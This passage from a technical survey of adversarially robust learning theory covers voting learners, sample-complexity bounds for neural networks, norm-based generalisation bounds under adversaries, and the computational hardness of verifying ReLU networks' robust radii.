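In the agnostic setting, RERM can make robust errors on its own training examples, so step 5 fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare each voter's errors with those of the best classifier for the whole sample. For each example i, let pᵢ be the largest share of the voters trained without i that mislabel any single allowed perturbation of xᵢ. They again fix a witness for each example. On the examples in A, h_A makes no more robust errors than the best classifier for the whole sample. It may do worse at the witnesses for the omitted examples, but a standard bound for a class of VC dimension v limits the difference. The sum of the pᵢ is therefore at most r plus a term of order √(vm), where r is the smallest number of robust errors that any classifier in the class makes on the sample.

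A majority vote could turn this into nearly 2r errors, because an example with pᵢ = ½ adds only one half to the sum but may count as a full error. The learner therefore chooses the voting threshold from data. It computes the share of voters that output +1 at each input, averages these shares over many initial segments of the sample, and picks the threshold with the fewest robust errors on a held-out third of the sample. A threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1 would cause an error on example i with probability exactly pᵢ. Some fixed threshold must do at least as well as a random one does on average, which removes the factor of 2.

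To get the sharp rate, the analysis also ignores the first α of the loss on each example. This replaces the √(vm) term with one of order v/α, which does not grow with the sample size. The learner itself never uses α. The agnostic bound in Montasser's paper, which comes from a general reduction to the realizable setting, has an extra factor of log² m under the square root.

### The bounds for networks

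To apply these theorems to networks, we only need the networks' ordinary VC dimensions. The table compares the resulting bounds with those for a single run of RERM, omitting constants and the terms in ε and δ. N is the number of hidden neurons. The last column gives an upper bound on the dual VC dimension, which determines the number of voters.

| Class | One run of RERM, max-norm adversary | Majority vote, any adversary | Dual VC dimension |
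|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces with d inputs | d + 1 | d + 1 | d |
| Sign networks | d·\|E\| log \|E\| | \|E\| log \|E\| | d log N |
| ReLU networks | W(N + d) | WL log W | dL log N |

For sign networks, the vote removes the factor of d that remained in the bound on the adversarial VC dimension. For the ReLU network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the figure falls from about 9 × 10⁷ to about 4 × 10⁶, which is also the figure without an adversary.

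The gain is larger when the adversary has more perturbations to choose from. If it has at most k for each example, the bound for RERM contains a factor of log k that is absent from the bound for the vote. That factor was about 3,200 for small changes to a 784-pixel image. The perturbation sets also don't need to share a shape or formula, so a sentence's set could contain all its paraphrases.

If the shape of the perturbation set varies from point to point, the adversarial VC dimension of halfplanes can be infinite, and RERM may return a halfplane that fails on half the data. But a vote of RERM halfplanes still needs only on the order of (3 + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting.

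The output is improper only relative to the original architecture, because a majority vote of sign networks is itself a sign network. Placing the networks side by side and connecting their outputs with equal weights to one more sign neuron gives a wider network with one extra layer. For example, 101 networks with 401 weights each become a single network with 40,603 weights. The sample bound still depends on the 401 weights of the small network, whereas a bound for RERM on the large architecture would depend on all 40,603.

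The majority vote of an odd number of ReLU networks is also a larger ReLU network. The vote is the sign of the median of the networks' scores, which ReLU neurons can compute from maxima and minima. They can compute a maximum exactly, since max{a, b} = b + max{0, a − b}, and a minimum in a similar way.

Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that this may be related to overparameterisation, the use of networks with far more weights than they need to fit the data. Both voting and widening give the learner more capacity than the original class has, but Hanneke and Shaeiri stress that no formal equivalence follows.

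### How many times RERM must run

Exact binomial bagging runs RERM on every subset of the sample, which is infeasible even for 100 examples. A random selection of subsets works almost as well if the share of selected voters that output +1 is close to the share among all voters. This has to hold at every input, because the adversary may use any of them. Each input acts as a classifier of voters, separating those that output +1 there from those that output −1. By standard learning theory, the number of voters needed is on the order of v\*, the VC dimension of this dual class. Montasser's learner uses on the order of v\* + log(1/δ) runs of RERM, which can be done in parallel, unlike the rounds of boosting in the 2019 method.

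For halfspaces and some neural networks, the VC and dual VC dimensions are much closer than Assouad's exponential limit allows. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020) notes that the two are equal or polynomially related for these classes, and Montasser lists feedforward networks with threshold activations among the polynomial cases.

The figures in the table come from counting regions, a step not in these papers. Take k sign networks with two inputs and 100 first-layer neurons each. Their neurons correspond to 100k lines that divide the plane into regions, and no network's output changes within a region. For k = 22 there are at most 2,421,101 regions, fewer than the 4,194,304 combinations of 22 labels, so the dual VC dimension is at most 21. The bound on the ordinary VC dimension of such a network with one hidden layer is about 5,570. With d inputs, the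 same count gives a dual bound of order d log N, whatever the upper layers contain. In a ReLU network each further layer can subdivide the regions again, which adds the factor L.

For some classes the dependence on v\* is unavoidable. Montasser proves that for every v there are classes of VC dimension v, with v\* = 2^(v+1) − 1, on which any learner that runs RERM fewer than v\* times can fail, meaning that its robust error exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many examples it has. The learner may combine the classifiers that RERM returns in any way, but it can get information about the class only through RERM.

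The case v = 1, v\* = 3 shows the idea. The class contains many classifiers h₁, h₂, h₃, and so on. Each input has a hidden correct label, and at most one classifier in the class mislabels it. Suppose RERM has returned only h₁ and h₂. Consider an input with correct label +1 that h₁ mislabels, and another with correct label −1 that h₂ mislabels. On both inputs, h₁ outputs −1 and h₂ outputs +1. The learner cannot distinguish the two inputs, although their correct labels differ, so it is wrong on one of them. With a third classifier, the majority label is always correct, because at most one of the three is wrong on any input.

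Ordinary learning has no such requirement. Montasser recalls that a majority vote of three classifiers, each trained by ordinary empirical risk minimisation on its own random sample, achieves the optimal rate in this setting. An adversary therefore greatly increases the number of training runs needed for some classes, but not the worst-case number of examples.

### Staying in or near the class

A vote of many networks costs more to store and run than one network does, so proper learners remain attractive. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that binomial bagging can produce one when the class has a finite *projection number* p. This is the smallest whole number p ≥ 2 with the following property: for any finite collection of classifiers from the class, some single member of the class agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/p of them dissent. Replacing the vote with that member gives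 a proper robust learner that needs order

(p·v log p + log(1/δ))/ε

examples in the realizable setting. In the class with private spots, the whole collection votes +1 everywhere with almost no dissent, but every member has spots of its own where it disagrees. The projection number of the full 2019 class is therefore infinite, as it must be for a class with no proper learner.

Tolerant learning has a slightly weaker requirement. The learner's robust error against an adversary that can move inputs by up to r only has to match the lowest robust error in the class against one that can move them by up to (1 + γ)r. For γ = 0.1, the learner's error under changes of up to 10 brightness levels only has to match the best network's error under changes of up to 11.

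Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, give a learner for this problem that runs RERM only once. In the realizable version, it trains a classifier against the larger radius, then labels each input z with that classifier's majority label over a small ball of radius γr around z. The smoothed classifier is wrong at z only if the original is wrong on at least half of this ball, so an isolated weak spot no longer matters. These errors fill at least a fixed fraction of the larger perturbation set, so a finite set of test points in each perturbation set is enough to detect them. The bound for adversaries with finitely many moves then applies.

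For Euclidean balls in d dimensions, this learner needs about

[v(log v + d log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ)]/ε

examples, up to further logarithmic factors. With 784 inputs and γ = 0.1, the term d log(1 + 1/γ) is about 1,900. The 2026 votes need neither this factor nor any tolerance. But they need order v\* trained classifiers, where Ashtiani and colleagues need one, whose decision boundary they adjust only slightly. They call their learners "almost proper". A second version, which also works in the agnostic setting, gives each input the label of the nearest point on a fine grid.

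The adjustment is necessary in general. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that, even with tolerance, some classes of VC dimension 1 have no proper learner that is robust to perturbations within Euclidean balls.

Weakening the loss can also help proper learners. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2023) considers adversaries who draw a perturbation at random. Requiring the classifier to be right on, say, 99% of the perturbations of each example does not restore proper learning, because the classifiers in a class may differ only in whether they fall just above or just below that cutoff. If the loss instead changes gradually with the share of perturbations the classifier gets wrong, minimising it on the training set properly learns every class of finite VC dimension, but the guarantee no longer covers the worst perturbation.

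### What the bounds take for granted

Every voter comes from an exact solution to the RERM problem, which can be computationally hard even for simple classes. In the realizable proof, step 5 requires each voter to correctly classify every perturbation of its training examples. Adversarial training seldom produces such a network and usually cannot verify that it has, so the theorem does not cover a vote of adversarially trained networks. Hanneke and Shaeiri propose testing whether such votes generalise better in practice.

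If RERM is efficient and v and v\* are moderate, Montasser's result implies that realizable robust learning is efficient too. This applies to halfspaces because Sundaram and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for them.

The theorem also compares the vote only with R\*, which may be high. A vote can do better than every classifier in its class, as the vote of the three classifiers with private spots does on the full set of 300 points, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

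Finally, the bounds match those for ordinary learning only in the worst case over distributions and perturbation sets. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues give an example of a distribution that is harder to learn with an adversary. For a mixture of two spherical Gaussians in d dimensions, ordinary learning needs a constant number of examples, while robust learning needs at least order √d/log d.

For particular perturbation sets, robust learning can also be much easier than the VC dimension suggests. The 2022 paper by Montasser and colleagues gives an example with infinitely many triples of inputs. In each triple, every classifier in the class labels one input +1 and another −1, and the third input lies in the perturbation set of exactly one of these two. Across the triples, the class labels the third inputs in every possible combination. A learner that can use all the perturbation sets needs no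 data, because it can give each third input the label of the input whose perturbation set contains it. But a vote of RERM classifiers uses only the perturbation sets of its training examples, so like any learner with that restriction, it has to guess on every triple it has not seen. This class has infinite VC dimension, so the 2026 bounds do not apply to it.

The same paper defines a more complicated dimension that determines, up to logarithmic factors, how many examples each combination of class and perturbation sets requires. The paper conjectures that this dimension is never much larger than the VC dimension, and Montasser's 2026 theorem proves it. Nobody has worked out the dimension for networks with norm-ball adversaries, so these networks might need fewer examples than the table gives.

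## Do norm-based bounds for linear classifiers extend through the layers?

A bound that depends on the number of weights gives no useful guarantee for a network with more weights than training examples. Norm-based bounds depend on the size of the weights instead, so in principle they can cover very wide networks. For linear classifiers, an adversary adds one explicit term to these bounds. For deeper networks, the standard proof fails, and most of its replacements either bound a different loss or depend on the number of weights again.

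### Fitting random signs

*Rademacher complexity* measures how well a class of functions can match random noise. Give each of m training inputs a sign σᵢ by tossing a coin, and find the function h in the class H whose outputs match these signs best. The complexity is the average quality of the best match over all the coin tosses:

Rad(H) = E[ max over h in H of (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₘh(xₘ))/m ].

A class with only one function has complexity 0. A class consisting of a function h with outputs ±1 and its negation −h has complexity of about 0.8/√m, or 0.008 for 10,000 examples. A class that can produce every pattern of ±1 has complexity 1, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that the resulting guarantee is uninformative.

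For losses between 0 and 1, the following holds for every function in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

expected loss ≤ training loss + 2 Rad(losses) + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2m)).

The theorem still applies if each loss is the worst the adversary can cause within U(x). The Rademacher complexity of these worst-case losses is the *adversarial Rademacher complexity*. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett introduced it in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018), and Khim and Loh introduced it independently.

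To connect this with classification errors, let f(x) be the classifier's score and call y·f(x) its margin on the example (x, y). The ramp loss is 1 when the margin is negative or zero, falls in a straight line, and reaches 0 at a chosen margin γ. It is never smaller than the error it replaces, and its slope is at most 1/γ. A standard contraction lemma then gives, with the same probability,

robust error ≤ share of training examples with worst-case margin below γ + (2/γ) Rad(worst-case margins) + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2m)).

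Doubling the weights of a linear classifier doubles both its margins and its complexity, so only the size of the weights relative to γ matters. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) note in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* that such margin bounds can explain learning even in classes of infinite VC dimension.

### The linear case

Take the linear scores w·x with ‖w‖ₚ ≤ M, where ‖w‖ₚ is the p-norm (|w₁|^p + … + |w_d|^p)^(1/p). By the dual-norm formula, an adversary with reach ρ lowers the margin from y(w·x) to y(w·x) − ρ‖w‖\*. The adversarial complexity is therefore

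E[ max over w of (Σ σᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ρ‖w‖\* Σ σᵢ)/m ].

The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the two maxima. The first part gives the ordinary complexity. In the second, the best choice is w = 0 if Σσᵢ is positive, and the largest dual norm in the class, D, if Σσᵢ is negative. The negative part of Σσᵢ has average size at most √m/2, so

ordinary complexity ≤ adversarial complexity ≤ ordinary complexity + ρD/(2√m).

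The lower bound comes from flipping every σᵢ and replacing w with −w, which leaves the expected value unchanged but reverses the sign of the adversary's term. Averaging the two versions cancels that term, so the adversarial complexity is at least the ordinary complexity. Yin and colleagues use the same trick to cancel the other term and show that the adversarial complexity is also at least a constant times ρD/√m. The upper bound is therefore tight up to a constant.

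The extra term is the complexity of one adjustable constant, between 0 and ρD, that is subtracted from every margin. Even a large constant barely changes the parameter count, which is why the VC dimension of halfspaces can stay at d + 1 while their Rademacher complexity grows.

Yin and colleagues study max-norm attacks, for which the dual norm is the 1-norm. If the class limits the Euclidean norm of w to M, the 1-norm of w can be as large as M√d, and the extra term is ρM√d/(2√m). More generally, if the class limits the p-norm of w for any p > 1, the extra term contains the factor d^(1−1/p), and the lower bound shows that no better proof can remove this factor. The factor disappears if the class limits the 1-norm instead.

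The √d factor may matter less than it seems to. Suppose 784-pixel images have Euclidean norm at most 10 and the adversary can change each pixel by 0.1. The ordinary complexity is at most 10M/√m, and the adversary adds at most 1.4M/√m, or 14% of that. At a higher resolution with the same range of pixel values, image norms also grow as √d, so the percentage stays the same. The dimension matters more when d grows but the input norm stays fixed.

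Awasthi and colleagues extend the result to attacks limited in any r-norm. The largest dual norm is then

D = M · max(1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p)),

which does not depend on d when 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1. Limiting the Euclidean norm of the weights is therefore enough against Euclidean attacks, while max-norm attacks call for a limit on the 1-norm. Such a limit has a cost, because it rules out classifiers that spread large weights over many inputs. With 784 equal weights, a 1-norm of M allows a Euclidean norm of only M/28.

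Awasthi and colleagues also give a tighter bound on the ordinary term. For 1 < p < 2, the usual bound computes a norm for each example and then combines these norms, whereas theirs computes a norm for each coordinate across all the examples and then combines those. For 16 examples in 16 dimensions, each with a single 1 in a different coordinate, and p = 4/3, the complexity is exactly 0.125M. The usual bound gives 0.43M and the new one gives 0.16M.

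For a single ReLU neuron without a threshold, they find nearly the same bound as in the linear case, except that positive examples within ρ of the origin don't count toward the ordinary term. The adversary can move such an example to the origin, where the neuron outputs 0 whatever its weights, so the example cannot help the class fit noise.

### Where layer peeling fails

Let A₁, …, A_L be the weight matrices of a ReLU network without thresholds. Let M_j be an upper bound on the Frobenius norm of A_j (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and let B be the largest norm of any training input.

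Layer peeling removes the matrices from the top down. Let g(x) be the vector that enters the last ReLU layer, so that the score is A_L · ReLU(g(x)). For a given g, the last matrix that fits the noise best points in the direction of Σσᵢ ReLU(g(xᵢ)), so the maximum over A_L is M_L times the length of that sum. The contraction lemma then removes the ReLU at the cost of a factor of 2:

Rad(L layers) ≤ 2M_L · Rad(L − 1 layers).

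Repeating this down to the linear layer gives a bound of order 2^L · B · M₁⋯M_L/√m. Noah Golowich and colleagues improved 2^L to √L by peeling inside a logarithm. For ten layers, this reduces the factor from 1,024 to about 3. Neither bound depends on the network's width.

With an adversary, each term of the sum becomes

σᵢ · min over x′ in U(xᵢ) of yᵢ A_L · ReLU(g(x′)).

The minimum over x′ now applies to the whole network's score, so the x′ that achieves it depends on the output weights A_L. Suppose a positive example at x = 0 can move anywhere in [−1, 1], and the hidden neurons output max{0, x} and max{0, −x}. With output weights (1, −1), the score is x and the worst input is −1. With (1, 1), the score is |x| and the worst input is 0. With (−1, 1), the score is −x and the worst input is +1. The hidden layer is the same in all three networks, but its outputs at the worst input are (0, 1),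 (0, 0) and (1, 0), so they cannot be treated as fixed while choosing A_L.

Removing A_L leaves a sum of terms σᵢg(xᵢ\*) at the full network's worst inputs xᵢ\*, not at the worst inputs for g, a mismatch that Xiao and colleagues describe. Switching to the worst inputs for g lowers the terms with σᵢ = +1 and raises those with σᵢ = −1, so neither sum bounds the other.

### Replacing the loss with a larger one

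Khim and Loh's tree of separately perturbed paths avoids the problem. Each perturbation affects only one first-layer neuron, where its worst effect is a known shift of ρ times the dual norm of that neuron's weights. The maximum over perturbations disappears from the formula and peeling works again. Their bound is of order

√L · ‖A₂‖⋯‖A_L‖ · (B‖A₁‖_F + ρD₁)/√m,

where ‖A_j‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron of layer j, ‖A₁‖_F is the Frobenius norm of the first matrix, and D₁ is the largest dual norm of a first-layer neuron's weights. The depth factor √L is the same as without an adversary, there is no explicit factor for width, and ρ appears in one added term, as in the linear case.

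Like the certified error of sign networks, the relaxed loss can be much larger than the true loss. Khim and Loh also consider it to require too much computation for large networks, because the number of paths is the product of the layer widths. Four hidden layers of 100 neurons each give 100 million paths. However, a shortcut not in the paper avoids computing each path separately. The best shift for a path depends only on its first-layer neuron and the sign of the product of the later weights. Each neuron therefore needs only two values, a lowest and a highest, and one pass through the network computes them all. This calculation is interval bound propagation, a standard method, so their theorem gives a norm-based guarantee for that method's certified error.

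Yin and colleagues use another relaxation for networks with one hidden layer, replacing the search for the worst perturbation with a semidefinite program. This is an optimisation over matrices that is solvable in polynomial time, and its value never underestimates the worst perturbation's effect. The resulting penalty depends on the weights but not on the example, so the same constant is subtracted from every margin, as in the linear case. The penalty adds a term of order ρb₁b₂/√m to an ordinary margin bound, where b₁ is the sum of the absolute first-layer weights and b₂ is the sum of the Euclidean norms of the output neurons' weight vectors. The input dimension does not appear explicitly, again because of the 1-norm.

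Xiao and colleagues object that bounds on surrogate losses do not explain the gap between robust training error and robust test error. These bounds start from the surrogate loss on the training set, which can be high even when adversarial training has brought the robust training error close to zero. They are still useful as upper limits on robust error when the surrogate loss is low.

### Covering the weights

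Xiao and colleagues gave the first bound on the adversarial Rademacher complexity of deep networks themselves. Their proof compares two networks on one example. Suppose the highest loss the adversary can cause is 0.9 for the first network, at the input a, and 0.6 for the second, at another input. The second network's loss at a is at most 0.6, so the two networks' losses differ by at least 0.3 at a. In general, the losses of two networks differ at some input in U(x) by at least as much as their worst-case losses differ. Xiao and colleagues call that input an *intermediate adversarial example*.

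Two networks with nearly equal weights have nearly equal outputs at every input in the ball, so their worst-case losses are also nearly equal. A fine enough grid of weight settings therefore approximates every worst-case loss in the class. The size of this grid, the *covering number*, gives an upper bound on the complexity. For a network whose largest layer has width k, the result is of order

(B + ρ) · k√(L log L) · M₁⋯M_L/√m.

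For max-norm attacks, the bound has another factor of √d, and B is now measured in the max norm. Limiting the sum of absolute weights into each neuron, instead of the Frobenius norms, removes this factor. Yin and colleagues had already proved that some such factor is necessary for networks when only the product of the spectral norms (the largest factor by which each matrix can stretch a vector) is limited. The adversarial complexity is then at least of order ρ√(d/m) times the limit on that product.

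The adversarial bound replaces B in the ordinary bound of Golowich and colleagues with B + ρ and adds a factor of k√(log L). The extra factor comes from the method and remains when ρ = 0. Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (B + ρ)M₁⋯M_L/√m, which has no width factor, so it is not known whether the adversary makes any dependence on width necessary.

The factor k√L comes from the square root of the number of weights W, a dependence that norm-based bounds were meant to avoid. A network's score on a training input is at most B·M₁⋯M_L, so a margin γ above that value is of no use. With the constants in the theorem, the bound on the gap between robust training loss and robust test loss is therefore at least 48√(W log(3L)/m), however small the weights are. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has 88,500 weights, not counting thresholds. It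 would need about 450 million training examples before the bound could fall below 1.

When the norms are large, a small change to the proof helps a great deal. The ramp loss never exceeds 1, so we can stop the covering argument at that scale instead of at the largest possible score. This step is not in the paper, and it gives

Rad(worst-case losses) ≤ 12√(W[1 + log(3L(B + ρ)M₁⋯M_L/γ)]/m),

with the norms inside a logarithm. If (B + ρ)M₁⋯M_L/γ is 10⁹, the 88,500-weight network needs about 1.2 billion examples for a bound below 1, instead of about 4 × 10²⁶. But this is essentially a bound that counts weights.

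*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) takes a similar approach. If two networks are close at every input, their worst-case losses are close too, so a cover that is uniform over inputs also works against an adversary. The paper makes the cover smaller by counting networks that compute the same function as one. Rescaling a hidden neuron's incoming weights and compensating in its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, which reduces the effective number of parameters by one per hidden neuron. Reordering the neurons in a layer also leaves the function unchanged. For the network with 200 hidden neurons, the saving from rescaling is about 0.2% of the parameters, so the bound still depends mainly on the number of weights.

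Awasthi and colleagues had earlier bounded the true adversarial complexity for one hidden layer of N neurons, with an extra factor of order √(dN), again the square root of the number of weights. They also tried to replace this factor with one that depends on the data. They group the examples by which hidden neurons are on, off or exactly at zero at the worst perturbation. Their bound depends on the largest number of groups and on the number of different groupings the class can produce. They sketch a limit on the number of groups, but the number of groupings could still be very large.

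### Adding noise to the weights

The closest match to an ordinary norm-based bound comes from PAC-Bayesian analysis, which studies how a trained network behaves when random noise is added to its weights. Jiancong Xiao, Ruoyu Sun and Zhi-Quan Luo extended such a bound to adversaries in 2023. In the form given by *S2O* (2026), which uses it to improve adversarial training, the gap is of order

(B + ρ) · L√(k log(Lk)) · S · √F / (γ√m),

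where S is the product of the spectral norms and F is the sum, over the layers, of the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. Setting ρ = 0 gives the ordinary bound that Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues proved for the same kind of network. For Euclidean attacks, therefore, the only change is from B to B + ρ. The bound applies to the true robust loss, not to a surrogate.

Spectral norms can be far smaller than Frobenius norms. For example, the 100 × 100 identity matrix has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 10. The table compares how the bounds depend on the network, leaving out constants, 1/γ and 1/√m. The last column gives the value for a network with ten such layers, also leaving out the factor B or B + ρ.

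| Bound | Loss | Dependence on the network | Ten identity layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer peeling (Golowich and colleagues) | ordinary | B√L · M₁⋯M_L | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Weight covering (Xiao and colleagues) | robust | (B + ρ)k√(L log L) · M₁⋯M_L | 5 × 10¹² |
| PAC-Bayesian (2023) | robust | (B + ρ)L√(k log(Lk)) · S√F | 8 × 10³ |

Other recent work obtains adversarial bounds for more specialised models. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies affine classifiers, where the attack enlarges the effective radius of the inputs, much as B becomes B + ρ. *On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers* (2025) uses covering numbers for quantum models. *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) does the same for networks built by unrolling an iterative algorithm, but its adversarial class contains no maximum over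 perturbations. Omitting the maximum avoids the main difficulty, but the resulting bound no longer guarantees robustness against every permitted attack.

### Do the norms track the measured gap?

Yin and colleagues tested the linear theory on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. They trained linear classifiers adversarially on 1,000 images at a time and found that a stronger penalty on the 1-norm of the weights reduced the gap between robust training error and robust test error. The same penalty also reduced the gap for a four-layer convolutional network trained on the full dataset.

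They also varied the number of pixels while keeping each image's Euclidean norm fixed. To get 3,136 pixels from 784, they replaced each pixel of value a with four pixels of value a/2. The gap grew with the number of pixels, as expected from the √d term. But each pixel was half as bright and the adversary could still change it by as much as before, so the classification task had also become harder.

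Xiao and colleagues trained 88 networks of the VGG family, a standard convolutional design, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The attack was projected gradient descent, or PGD, which takes repeated small steps that increase the loss while staying within the allowed range, here 8/255 per pixel. These are the error rates for the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Error measured | Training set | Test set | Gap |
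|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ordinary | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 points |
| Standard | robust | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Adversarial | ordinary | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 points |
| Adversarial | robust | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 points |

Relative to their margins, adversarially trained networks consistently had a larger product of weight norms than networks with standard training. Xiao and colleagues use this to explain why the adversarially trained networks also have a larger ordinary gap. They attribute the further increase from 26 to 59 points to the factors in the bound that depend on the adversary. The zero gap in the second row does not contradict this explanation, because that network fails on every training example as well as every test example.

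This is a correlation, but the experiments with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, test the relationship more directly. Stronger weight decay reduced both the norms and the robust gap. It also increased the training error, and at a setting of 0.009 the network learned nothing, with 90% error on both training and test data. Part of the reduction in the gap therefore came from a worse fit to the training data. Even at the setting with the smallest norms, their product was 6.0 × 10¹², higher than the 1.9 × 10¹² under standard training.

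The bounds are also far too large to predict the gap. Xiao and colleagues report values above 10⁹ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10, although a gap between two error rates cannot exceed 1. The true complexity is not small either. *Does Order Matter* (2026) uses the Rademacher theorem in reverse to infer a lower bound on complexity from a robust generalisation gap. The same reasoning applied to the 58.90-point gap, with 50,000 training images and δ = 0.01, gives a complexity of at least about 0.28 for the robust losses. The maximum for losses between 0 and 1 is 0.5, so even the exact complexity would give a weak guarantee for any class that contains this network.

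## Can a network's robust radius be computed as a halfspace's can?

The robust radius of a classifier at an input is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label. For a halfspace, it is exactly the absolute value of the score divided by the dual norm of the weights. For ReLU networks, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute it in every case unless P = NP. Engineers therefore either compute a lower bound on the radius or run an exact search that may take exponential time.

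### A logic puzzle inside a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given region makes a ReLU network produce a given kind of output. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, which asks whether some setting of true/false variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". Sälzer and Lange (2022) found gaps in the proof and repaired them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. The original proof used a pair of ReLU neurons meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, but an input of ½ also passes the neurons' test.

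One version of the repaired proof needs only one hidden layer. Write relu(z) for max{0, z}. Each variable gets an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and the network computes

F(x) = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ relu(1 − s_C(x)).

The first sum runs over the variables and uses two neurons for each, because |xᵢ − ½| = relu(xᵢ − ½) + relu(½ − xᵢ). The second sum runs over the clauses, and s_C(x) is the sum of the values of the three terms in clause C, where a variable has the value xᵢ and its negation has the value 1 − xᵢ.

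The first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. At such a point, the penalty is 0 for a true clause and 1 for a false one. F can therefore reach n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution. For the single clause "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃", the penalty is relu(x₃ − x₁ − x₂). F is 1.5 at seven corners of the cube and 0.5 at (0, 0, 1), the one setting that makes the clause false.

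Let the network output the sign of F(x) − n/2, and take the centre of the box, where every coordinate is ½, as the input. F is 0 there, so the label is −1. A max-norm adversary with reach r below ½ can raise F to at most nr, which is less than the n/2 needed to change the label. With a reach of ½, it can reach every point in the box. The robust radius at the centre is therefore exactly ½ if the formula has a solution and larger if it has none, so any algorithm that computes robust radii exactly also solves 3-SAT.

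The problem is in NP because, once we guess which neurons are on, linear programming can find a suitable input or show that none exists. Sälzer and Lange note that verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded.

Exact verification can remain hard even when the weights are not finely tuned. Soltanalian (2026) showed this in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, using a similar network with four ReLU neurons per clause. The network's highest output over the box is (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number of clauses that any setting of the variables leaves false. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas with u = 0 from those with u at least m/10, and the highest outputs in the two cases differ by at least m/30. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ on every weight closes that gap with probability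 at most e^(−m/8). An exact verifier that ran in expected polynomial time on every such noisy network would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for all of NP. The noise is added to worst-case networks, so trained networks may still be easier to verify.

### Approximate radii

Guaranteeing even an approximate radius, which might be enough in practice, is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can return a lower bound on the 1-norm radius and guarantee that the true radius is at most about ln n times that bound, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, this factor is about 9.2.

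A stronger statement follows from Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. They study the problem of deciding whether a network's score is positive anywhere, which is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Take an input where the score is not positive. The distance from there to a positive score is finite if such a score exists and infinite otherwise. An algorithm that approximated the radius within any factor at all would have to tell these cases apart. (This argument, which is not in the paper, needs unbounded inputs, whereas pixel values have limits.)

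The difficulty depends heavily on the number of inputs. With ℓ − 1 hidden layers of n neurons and d inputs, a ReLU network has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. For a fixed depth and a fixed small d, a program can check every piece in polynomial time, but for 784 pixels the exponent is too large for this to be practical. Froese and colleagues also argued that no algorithm could do much better than this enumeration. Their argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT needs exponential time and which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The NP-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis.

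### Following the ball through the layers

A halfspace classifier maps the adversary's ball to an interval of scores, and only the end nearest the threshold matters. Inside a network, the ball's image is more complicated. A max-norm ball is a box, which the first layer's weights map to a polytope. The ReLU then sets every negative coordinate to zero. If the polytope crosses a coordinate hyperplane, the result is a union of polytopes that need not be convex.

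Suppose x ranges over [−1, 1] and two neurons receive x and −x. The pairs (x, −x) form a straight segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). The ReLU turns this segment into a bent path from (0, 1) to the origin and then to (1, 0). The next layer can bend both halves again.

With just two neurons per layer, the number of linear pieces in a network's function can grow exponentially with depth. The function 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Applying another copy to the output doubles the number of pieces, so 20 copies, with 40 neurons in total, divide [0, 1] into 1,048,576 pieces. Having few inputs therefore does not make a deep network easy to verify. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer.

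### Two cheap bounds

We can avoid tracking the pieces by bounding how fast the score can change. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance t changes the output by at most Kt. The score then cannot reach the threshold within a distance of |score − threshold|/K, which is therefore a certified radius. For a halfspace, K is the dual norm of w and the formula gives the exact radius. For a network, the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector is a valid K.

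On [−1, 1], the network f(x) = relu(x + 1) − relu(x) assigns the label +1 whenever f(x) is above −0.5. Since relu(x + 1) is never smaller than relu(x), f is never negative. Its exact range on this interval is [0, 1], so no change to x, however large, can flip the label.

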